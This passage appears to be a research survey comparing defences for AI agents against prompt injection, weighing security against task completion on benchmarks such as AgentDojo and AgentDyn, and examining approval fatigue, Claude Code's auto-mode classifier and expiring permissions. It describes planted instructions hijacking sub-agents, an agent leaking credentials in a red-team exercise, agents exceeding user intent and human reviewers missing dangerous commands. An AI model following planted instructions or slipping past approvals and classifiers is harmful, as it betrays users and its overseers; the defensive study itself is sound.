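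The samples are also small. With the policies off, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between ELBA and CaMeL runs from −8.4 to +35.9 percentage points with Opus 4.7 and from −24.0 to +14.5 with GPT 5.4, so both intervals include zero. With the policies on, the interval for GPT 5.4, +2.9 to +41.8, favours ELBA, but the interval for Opus 4.8, −7.4 to +34.1, includes zero. Zhou and colleagues give no intervals for the effect of turning the policies on, but all eight comparisons in the table show a loss, and the smallest is 6 tasks out of 21, so the policies almost certainly reduced utility.

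The runs under attack give narrower intervals. In the 105 combinations that used AgentDojo's simplest attack, ELBA's lead with the policies off was between 8.0 and 27.9 points for Opus 4.7, but between −5.5 and +9.3 for GPT 5.4. With the policies on, the lead was at least 17 points for both. These runs suggest that the difference between the two models is real, but they repeat the same 21 tasks with five different attacks, so they are weaker evidence about new tasks than 105 separate tasks would be.

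ELBA's total running time was about three times CaMeL's, mainly because it replans by calling the language model again whenever a decision depends on data.

### When every attack fools the model

In all these runs, both systems resisted every attack, even with the policies off. The policies stopped the systems from completing many tasks and gave no measurable protection against these attacks with these models. But attackers keep improving their methods, and Zhou and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if an attack always worked.

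In ELBA, an agent gives each piece of outside data to a sub-agent along with a task. The researchers changed this so that whenever the data contained planted text, the sub-agent received only the data. The sub-agent then carried out the attacker's instructions as if they were its task. The researchers ran all 105 combinations seven times for each model.

| Model | Attacks resisted, policies off | Attacks resisted, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
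|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 57.8% | 100% | 71.2% | 47.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62.6% | 100% | 75.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT 5.4 | 84.5% | 100% | 75.9% | 46.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 73.5% | 100% | 67.2% | 40.0% |

For Opus 4.7, the 95% interval for tasks completed is 46.1% to 49.3% with the policies on and 70.1% to 72.2% with them off. These intervals measure variation across the seven repetitions and don't show how the system would do on other tasks. The 100% figure includes a correction. AgentDojo counted an attack as successful in 29 of the 2,940 runs with policies on because the agent had visited a certain web address. The researchers checked all 29 by hand and found that none had revealed anything or led to a forbidden action.

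The policies' effect on attacks varied much more between models than their effect on completed tasks. With Opus 4.7, they stopped 310 attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by 172. With GPT 5.4, they stopped 114 attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by 220. This is roughly what one would expect, since the number of attacks stopped depends on how often attacks would otherwise succeed, while the number of tasks lost depends mostly on what the user's tasks require. We can't judge from these counts alone whether the policies are worth using with either model, because one leaked password may matter more than dozens of unfinished tasks.

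### TACIT and the secret files

In TACIT's own safety test, by contrast, protection raised utility. Odersky and colleagues had an agent in the cloud work on a small software project with a folder of secrets, including API keys, a database and confidential documents. Some of the 12 user tasks were routine, such as listing the functions described in a README file, and others needed the secret material, such as summarising a confidential incident report or anonymising employee reviews. The researchers combined each task with each of 10 planted attacks, for 120 runs. In another 11 runs, the user's own request was malicious, and in 6 of these the user pretended to have a legitimate reason for wanting the secrets.

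Each model did everything twice, once with the secret files sealed as `Classified` values and once with them as ordinary text.

| Model | Tasks completed, unsealed | Tasks completed, sealed | Runs with a leak, unsealed | Runs with a leak, sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.3% | 99.2% | 2 of 131 | 0 of 131 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 88.3% | 90.0% | 11 of 131 | 0 of 131 |

Sonnet completed 19 more of the 120 tasks when the files were sealed. Odersky and colleagues think the low unsealed figure may be an artefact of their set-up. Sonnet tended to put a lot of effort into each task and often ran out of turns or time, and when it noticed an attack, it sometimes stopped to warn the user instead of finishing. This plausibly explains the unsealed failures, but not why the same model had so little trouble with the same attacks when the files were sealed. A model that can't see a secret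 may spend less effort deciding whether the secret is safe to handle, but nobody has tested this. MiniMax gained only two tasks, which could easily be chance.

The tasks also suited the restriction. Summarising a confidential report needs only the trusted local model and the user's screen, and TACIT lets sealed text reach both. None of the example tasks required sending secret text anywhere else, such as to a web service the user had chosen. An information-flow policy may barely hinder the tasks when its designers know in advance where the data needs to go. ELBA's Slack tasks came from a benchmark that other people had written, which is probably a large part of why its policies hindered them so much more.

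Odersky and colleagues also moved all four AgentDojo suites to TACIT, using the two models for which CaMeL's designers had published results.

| Suite | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | o4-mini, CaMeL | o4-mini, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Office work | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

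TACIT's results against CaMeL were mixed, although the TACIT paper describes the two systems' utility as comparable. TACIT did better in two of the eight comparisons, one of them by a very large margin because CaMeL completed almost no travel tasks with Gemini. CaMeL did better in the other six, including by nearly 29 points on office work with o4-mini. The CaMeL figures come from its designers' own paper, so differences in prompts and model versions may have affected the comparison.

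Each system let through one attack according to AgentDojo's scoring. In TACIT's run with the hotel reviews, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and the scoring program counted the attack as successful because the answer contained the other hotel's name. The policy allowed the agent to show public reviews to its user, so it had worked as intended. The lack of an unprotected agent in the comparison is a more serious gap. Without one, the comparison can't show how many tasks TACIT's restrictions kept the agent from completing, or how many of the attacks would have failed against these models without protection.

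### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Planning in advance caused CaMeL to fail few extra tasks in the Slack suite when its policies were off. This may have more to do with AgentDojo's tasks than with CaMeL. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require an agent to revise its plan after seeing a result. In a typical banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a named file. The agent can tell from the request alone that it must read the file and then send the money.

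AgentDyn is a new benchmark of 60 tasks, 20 each in shopping, GitHub and daily life, all of which need replanning. For example, if a payment exceeds $500, the simulated bank may require verification and email a one-time code, which the agent has to find and enter. An agent trying to upload changes to a shared code repository may find that they conflict with somebody else's. The average task takes 7.1 steps and involves about three applications, compared with 3.5 steps and between one and two applications in AgentDojo.

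Every task in AgentDyn also depends on at least one helpful instruction from somebody other than the user, such as the bank's message about the code. AgentDojo contains few such instructions, so a defence can do well there by ignoring every instruction it finds in outside data, but the same approach does badly on AgentDyn. ProtectAI, one of the defences Li and colleagues tested, uses a trained classifier to detect injected instructions. Agents using it completed at most one of the 60 tasks.

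The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed when not under attack. The last column shows the highest rate of successful attacks among the four models. Spotlighting is included for comparison. It marks outside text so that the model is less likely to follow instructions in it, but doesn't restrict what the agent can do.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Highest attack success |
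|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% | 10.0% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 10.0% | 27.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 11.7% | 5.9% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama completed only six tasks without any defence, so its column shows little about how much the defences reduce task completion. With the three commercial models, the defences that restrict what an agent can do stopped most or all attacks, but each also made the agents fail a large share of the tasks. CaMeL stopped every attack on this benchmark but the agents using it completed no tasks, which is the same result as an agent that is switched off.

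Li and colleagues examined why each design failed. Tool Filter chooses the tools for a task at the start and removes the rest. It often removed one that the agent needed later, such as the email tool in a shopping task, because nothing in the request had suggested it. Progent can change its rules as the agent works, but it chose rules poorly when there were many tools. Over long tasks, its mistakes accumulated until it blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT, an earlier design by some of the same researchers, also derives constraints from an initial plan. When the agent departs from the plan, a separate validator decides whether to let it continue. This let DRIFT complete many tasks that CaMeL failed, but its constraints still depended too much on the first plan.

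### What CaMeL's zero means

Coverage can be above zero even when utility is zero, because the model may fail to write programs that are permitted. In the payment example, CaMeL's privileged model could write a program that pays, checks whether the bank has asked for a code, and if so searches the inbox, has the quarantined model extract the code, and enters it. Planning in advance allows this, but the model would have to foresee the bank's request, and a task with seven steps may involve several such surprises. A program that handled all the likely ones would be long, and most of it would never run.

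For some other tasks, no program written in advance can do the task. One AgentDyn request asks the agent to follow the instructions in a colleague's email about updating a repository, and a program can't contain a branch for every instruction a colleague might give. CaMeL's central rule is that the content of an email must not determine the agent's actions, but here the user wants it to. Dropping that rule would let the agent do the task but would also remove the protection.

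This is harder to fix than a missing feature such as memory mapping in WASI, which WALI could add safely. A colleague's to-do list and an attacker's instructions can arrive in the same inbox in the same form. A policy that allows one and blocks the other needs further information, such as who sent the message or which actions the user would accept from that sender.

With GPT-4o under attack and no defence, utility was around 50% on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Li and colleagues compared several defences for GPT-4o on the two benchmarks. Most kept utility above 50% on AgentDojo, but every one cut it sharply on AgentDyn. The AgentDojo results alone would have suggested that these restrictions barely reduce utility.

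### Older models and nobody to ask

Li and colleagues chose the four models in the table, which were already old when the benchmark appeared, because newer models had probably been trained on the best-known attacks, which would hide weaknesses in the defences. They also tested eight other models, and the restrictive designs still performed poorly with better models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the tasks without a defence, 28.3% with DRIFT and 16.7% with Progent. GPT-5.1 fell from 61.7% to 15.0% with Progent and to 1.7% with DRIFT. CaMeL scored zero with all twelve models.

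The restrictions prevented fewer attacks on newer models. Progent reduced the attack success rate against Sonnet 4.5 from 0.9% without a defence to 0.2%, but it also cut the number of completed tasks by more than three-quarters. Attacks that the researchers designed specifically for these scenarios succeeded 3.0% of the time against the undefended model. Li and colleagues consider all their attacks weak against recent models and say that their benchmark mainly tests usefulness. A real attacker with time to experiment might succeed far more often, so these figures probably understate the value of the protection.

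One instruction in the test may have made the designs look worse than they would in use. Agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation when something unexpected came up, such as a request for a one-time code, and the task failed because the benchmark had no user to answer. Li and colleagues therefore told every agent to complete its tasks without asking. This was reasonable for an automatic test, but it ruled out the most obvious way to handle an unforeseen step. Progent's designers say it needs approval for any change that adds a right, and a user who had just tried to pay a large bill would presumably have approved a search for the bank's email.

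### PACE and rights taken from the request

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system meant to avoid the problem by fixing what the agent may do but not the order in which it does it. The agent plans freely, and the system checks each tool call in two ways just before it runs. The first check, a form of information-flow control, looks for a path by which untrusted or secret data could reach a harmful action through the call. The second compares the call's effects with a set of rights derived from the user's request. Text that the agent reads later can't add to these rights.

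They ran PACE on AgentDyn with newer models than the original test had used. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Defence | Qwen-3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | gpt-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 65.0% | 74.8% |
| PACE | 60.5% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| DRIFT | 29.8% | 13.4% | 14.6% |
| Progent | 27.0% | 9.8% | 11.3% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 3.8% | 0% |

CaMeL's 3.8% with DeepSeek confirms that permitted programs exist for at least a few of these tasks. PACE lost at most three points and allowed almost no attacks. (The exact attack rates are doubtful. The paper gives 0.06% for one group of 180 cases, where a single success would already be 0.56%.)

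Another experiment in the same paper casts doubt on this apparent solution to the trade-off. To find out what each part of PACE contributes, the researchers ran Qwen on 60 AgentDyn cases with different parts switched on.

| Parts switched on | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 25.0% |
| Data-flow check only | 0% | 0% |
| Rights check only | 36.7% | 1.7% |
| Complete PACE | 33.3% | 0% |

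On these cases, PACE halved the number of completed tasks. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the subset has a different mix of tasks from the full benchmark, but that explanation seems incomplete. PACE completed 339 of the 560 cases in the full results. The subset figure comes from the same run, so PACE must have completed 20 of the 60 cases in the subset (about 33%) and 319 of the other 500 (about 64%). Yet the undefended agent did slightly better on the subset than on the full benchmark, so the 60 cases were not simply harder. Until somebody explains the difference, the estimated loss of three points or less is uncertain.

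In these tests, the rights check, which restricts what an agent may do, reduced utility much less than the data-flow check, which restricts what may influence the agent. The data-flow check stopped every attack but also kept the agent from completing any task, much as CaMeL did. The rights check stopped nearly as many attacks and left more than half of the undefended agent's utility. The gap was wider on 198 AgentDojo cases, where both checks stopped all the attacks. The agent completed 76.8% of the tasks without a defence, 64.6% with the rights check and 13.6% with only the data-flow check.

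The complete PACE system keeps its utility by letting the rights check overrule the data-flow check. On the AgentDyn cases, the data-flow check found a path to cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls, or 88%. Almost any useful action in these tasks depends on something the agent has read, so strictly forbidding that dependence would block nearly everything. PACE usually let these calls run if the rights check approved them. But its proof that harmful data flows can't complete applies to a stricter configuration, which never overrules a block. The researchers did not measure that configuration's utility, and the row for the data-flow check gives little reason to expect it to be high.

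Deriving rights from the request also can't stop an attack that uses only those rights. If the user asks the agent to send a payment, an attacker may only need to change the recipient or the amount, and PACE must then rely on detailed conditions on the arguments. The researchers checked all 629 combinations of user task and attack in their version of AgentDojo. In 375 (60%), the attacker's goal required a right that the request did not grant. In the other 40%, some other check would have to stop the attack. The researchers also had a program search for new attacks against 30 combinations. It succeeded in 21 when the agent had no defence and in none when it had PACE, but all 30 came from the 60% in which the attack needed an extra right.

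Li, Wen and colleagues tested ten defences on AgentDyn, and Li, Wang and colleagues compared PACE with several of them, but neither group included a typed-code design such as ELBA, TACIT or LACUNA. The papers on ELBA and TACIT report results on AgentDojo, not AgentDyn. ELBA should have an advantage over CaMeL on such tasks, because its agents can read the bank's message before writing the next piece of code. However, its policies would reduce the agent's rights as soon as it read an untrusted email, and in AgentDyn the agent often has to act on what an email says. A developer could add a function that takes a one-time code from the bank's email and passes it on without giving the email any other influence, but somebody would have to foresee every other unexpected case too.

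## Approvals and permissions granted during a task

AgentDyn instructed its agents never to ask for confirmation, so many of them failed when a task needed a permission they didn't have. In ordinary use, an agent can ask a person for the permission or receive it temporarily under a rule someone wrote beforehand. Suppose an agent may read a user's email but not send any, and the user asks it to answer an invitation. If the agent can't ask for permission to send, the task fails. If it asks and the user clicks "allow", it sends the reply. A test then records a completed task, but not that the user had to stop work and decide whether the request was safe.

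A file chooser avoids this interruption, but people often hand a job to an agent so that they don't have to choose files themselves. When an agent lacks a right it needs, someone will therefore usually have to decide whether to grant it.

### Counting the interruptions

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) proposed measuring an agent's autonomy as the share of its consequential actions that it can carry out without a person's approval while security holds. Consequential actions include paying a bill but not reading a calendar. Security holds if every consequential action complies with an information-flow policy or has a person's approval.

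In their experiments they report two related counts. If v is the number of times an agent needs a person during a task, then:

request load = sum of v over all completed tasks

completion at k = (tasks completed with v ≤ k) ÷ (all tasks)

Completion at k = 0 measures what the agent can do alone. With no limit on k, the formula gives the utility that benchmarks usually report for an unprotected agent.

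Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests of defences were unfair because the protected agent couldn't ask for approval, while the unprotected agent ran as if someone had approved every action. They made the unprotected agent request approval for each consequential action, as several commercial products do. The table shows their results for GPT-5 on AgentDojo, averaged over five repetitions.

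| Agent | Completed with no requests | Completed with at most one request | Completed with unlimited requests | Request load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with data labels | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The first two agents have the same utility, but the one with data labels needs about a fifth fewer approvals because it requests approval only when an action would break the policy. The ordinary agent completes about a third of the tasks without approvals and nearly two-thirds with a single approval per task.

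By this measure, information-flow control increases what an agent can do alone, although it made agents fail many tasks in the earlier experiments. It saves time for users who would otherwise review every action, but those who would otherwise let the agent run unchecked get fewer tasks completed.

### Prudentia and the to-do list

Fides, an earlier system, hides untrusted text from the planning model by storing it in variables, much as CaMeL does. Unlike CaMeL's privileged model, the planner can open a variable and read the text, but from then on Fides treats its decisions as untrusted, and its consequential actions generally need approval. The planner isn't given these rules, so it sometimes opens a variable needlessly.

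Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on Fides, includes the policy for using each tool in the description it gives the planner. Before opening a variable, the planner must write down why it needs the text and which tools it will use afterwards. It can then ask the user to endorse the text, which marks the text as trusted. If it only needs to show the user information, it can open the variable without asking. In one run, the agent summarised three appointments and found a password-reset link without asking the user to endorse anything.

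Endorsement helps most when a message contains several jobs. If a colleague emails a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But this one decision is riskier, because a user who overlooks a planted line in the email has approved whatever it leads the agent to do. Separate requests would have shown the user the harmful action itself. An endorsement and an approval count equally toward the request load.

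The benefit also depends on the model. With o4-mini, Prudentia's request load was 19.2, compared with 36.8 for Fides, but it completed slightly fewer tasks. With GPT-4o, its request load was 23.8, about three times Fides's 7.8, and it completed fewer tasks without help. Each task with GPT-4o also cost four to ten times as much as with the labelled ordinary agent, though still less than seven cents.

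Kolluri and colleagues ran a second test on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit containing planted instructions. Across four models, the attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, and it needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task. Prudentia resisted every attack, requested no approvals, and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with every model. However, the user only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, which it could do without reading any untrusted text. WASP therefore provides no evidence about tasks like AgentDyn's, where the agent has to act on what a message says.

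No person approved any actions in either test. Kolluri and colleagues counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed that users would approve the legitimate ones and stop the attacks. They left out failed tasks, and in most of those the agent kept attempting actions that broke the policy. A real user would have been asked to approve those actions too, so the true number of interruptions would be higher.

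### Approval by habit

The best evidence on whether people review such requests comes from figures Anthropic has published on Claude Code, its programming agent. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the agent originally asked before every file change, shell command and network connection, and that users began to pay less attention within weeks. An operating-system sandbox then reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent could work inside its folder without asking. Anthropic measured this in internal use, so the figure may differ for other developers.

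*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users approved about 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%. These rates don't prove that people were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in a hundred were dangerous. The 84% reduction in prompts is also limited as evidence, since it doesn't measure how many of the missing prompts would have caught a mistake or how many tasks failed because of the sandbox.

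Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules allowed any Python or similar script, which can do practically anything. Java developers had likewise granted every permission when choosing the right ones took too much work.

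Usage data can't show how many dangerous requests people approve, because nobody knows which requests were dangerous. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, but didn't let the command run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

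The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and they may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. People would probably be more careful with their own files. The decline during a session is also weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, since testers who click through quickly may reach the fiftieth prompt more often than careful ones. Even so, 13.6% is far from the reliable human review that Kolluri and colleagues assumed.

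Anthropic responded by replacing most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that checks whether each action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. This "auto mode" became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code prompts the user again. An action blocked by mistake therefore usually leads to another attempt rather than the failure of the whole task.

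The classifier blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment. In the March tests, an earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Among sessions that its safety system had already flagged, Anthropic also found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those approved manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so different kinds of work could explain some of the gap. Anthropic had a commercial interest in a result that favoured fewer interruptions, though it published the classifier's misses.

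Anthropic decided against relying on approvals for Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, because many users can't judge a shell command. Its first version ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that could reach only the folders the user had shared, and no component could grant an exception. An agent confined this way will fail some tasks that Claude Code could finish by asking for permission, but the boundary still works if somebody deceives the user. In one internal exercise, a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a harmful prompt, and Claude sent out secret credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. Asking the deceived employee for approval would have offered little protection.

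### Fewer and clearer requests

Those who still want a person to decide blame the requests, saying that users see too many and can't easily tell what each would allow. The experiment with testers offers only modest support for reducing the number. Even if fatigue explains the whole decline during a session, rested users still missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Clearer questions might help more, since Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently read the plans, but they may have rejected many because they wanted a different result, not because they saw a danger.

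*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to request approval less often by calculating the least access a plan requires. It uses the permissions that services such as Gmail and Slack already define for outside applications. Each permission allows a set of operations, such as listing or deleting messages. MiniScope places one permission below another if the second allows everything the first does.

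When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope chooses permissions to

minimise Σ cost(p) · x(p)

where x(p) is 1 if it requests permission p and 0 if it doesn't, and every operation in the plan must fall under at least one chosen permission. The cost of a permission is the number of operations it allows. Suppose a plan needs two operations, and the narrowest permission for each allows 8 operations. If a third permission allows 12 operations including both of these, MiniScope requests that one, because 12 is less than 16. Choosing the narrowest permission for each operation separately would have missed it. Such choices are common, since in Google Calendar more than one branch of the hierarchy covers 24 of the 37 operations.

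The user can then refuse the permission or allow it once, for the session, or always. In the invitation example, the agent would first request read-only access to Gmail. If a planted instruction in the email made the agent add a deletion to its plan, MiniScope would have to request much broader access, and the user might notice.

Zhu and colleagues compared these calculations with permissions chosen by language models. The commercial models identified the minimum access needed in 70% to 83% of cases, and the open-source models in only 20% to 34%. When the commercial models were wrong, they mostly granted too much access. Some real products also requested too much. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations, including deletion, when the functions it advertised needed 32.

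MiniScope estimated the number of interruptions by having a language model write three months of Gmail requests and simulating four kinds of user. The system required confirmation for 18% to 60% of the requests, depending on the user. A simulated security-conscious user faced about a quarter as many confirmations as under a system with a separate permission for every operation. Grouping permissions thus reduced the number of confirmations in the simulation, but simulating users can't establish whether real people would review the remaining ones more carefully.

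MiniScope can only be as precise as the permissions that services offer. *OAuthHub* (2026) found that Google's permissions are often too coarse, so applications have to fetch more data than they need and discard the excess. An agent that wants to read one invitation may have to request access to the whole mailbox. Which set of permissions counts as "least" also depends on how MiniScope scores them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether only one set can have the lowest score. If two sets tie but allow different things, the calculation gives no reason to prefer either.

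A request can also mislead when the tool does more than its description mentions. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that writes a file and also sends usage statistics over the network. A user who approves "write file" wouldn't know about the second effect. The paper's system analyses the tool's code in advance and lists every kind of effect it might have. Since this analysis can't tell which file the tool will write, the tool's developer must also wrap each effect in a small sandbox that the user's software configures for every call. The analysis then checks that the developer uses these sandboxes correctly.

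Adam and colleagues tested the approach by replaying recorded sessions of three programming scenarios, each in a harmless and a harmful version. The approach made the right decision in all six cases. Code analysis alone was right in five, but blocked a legitimate file change because the tool could have written anywhere. A single fixed sandbox around all the tools was right in three. The researchers designed the three scenarios themselves, so the test shows that the approach can work, but not how often it would.

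MiniScope determines which permissions a plan needs but relies on the services' descriptions of what each operation does. Adam and colleagues' system determines what a tool does, but someone else has to supply the policy. Combining the two might produce permission requests that are both narrow and accurate, though neither group tested its requests on real users.

### Rights that expire

One of Zhu and colleagues' simulated users always clicked "always allow" and soon stopped seeing requests, because the agent had accumulated every permission it was likely to need. Fewer interruptions can thus mean that the agent still holds old permissions, which an attacker could exploit or the agent could misuse by mistake. *CreepScope* (2026) likewise distinguishes authorising each call correctly from maintaining least privilege over time.

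Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, describes Portico, which gives a programming agent temporary rights and takes them back automatically. Before the task, somebody writes a contract listing the files and commands the agent starts with, the extra rights it may request, and the events that end each grant. In one example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its tests:

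1. The agent discovers that it also needs to change a second file and requests access.
2. The contract permits this, so Portico gives the agent a handle for that file without interrupting anybody.
3. The agent edits the file, and the tests pass.
4. Portico revokes the handle. If the agent tries to use it again, Portico refuses.

A request for an unrelated file of packaging notes fails at any stage, because the contract doesn't cover it. The model may still have the second file's name after step 4, but the name doesn't give it access. The agent can't keep or reopen a grant by claiming to still need it, because Portico relies on events it can verify, such as a test result. Redell's revocable forwarder worked in much the same way, but another program had to decide when to switch it off.

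Santos-Grueiro tested Portico on 37 small programming tasks, running each five times with the model Qwen3-Coder 30B. Many of the tasks needed a file or command outside the agent's initial permissions.

| Access | Runs completed | Runs that stayed within the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 92% |
| A fixed, broad list | 97% | 92% |
| Portico's starting rights only | 21% | 100% |
| Portico with temporary grants | 87% | 100% |

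Temporary grants recovered most of the lost tasks. The perfect scores in the last column are less impressive than they look, because Portico enforced the same contract that defined which actions counted as violations.

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never ended them. Both versions completed the task in all ten runs. The agent could reuse its old access in all ten runs without revocation and in none with Portico. This result follows from the design, so it mainly confirms that the software works. In six further cases, the model received a planted instruction to misuse its old access after the grant should have ended. The harmful action succeeded in all six cases without revocation and in none with it.

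Revocation can also come too early. In a supplementary test on real software projects, covering 42 combinations of task and model, Portico completed 31 and the version without revocation completed all 42. Some contracts ended a grant before the agent had finished or offered no way to renew it, and in other cases the model didn't ask again. A person could approve a renewal, but would be interrupted again. Somebody must also write each contract, including every extra right the agent might legitimately need, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long that takes.
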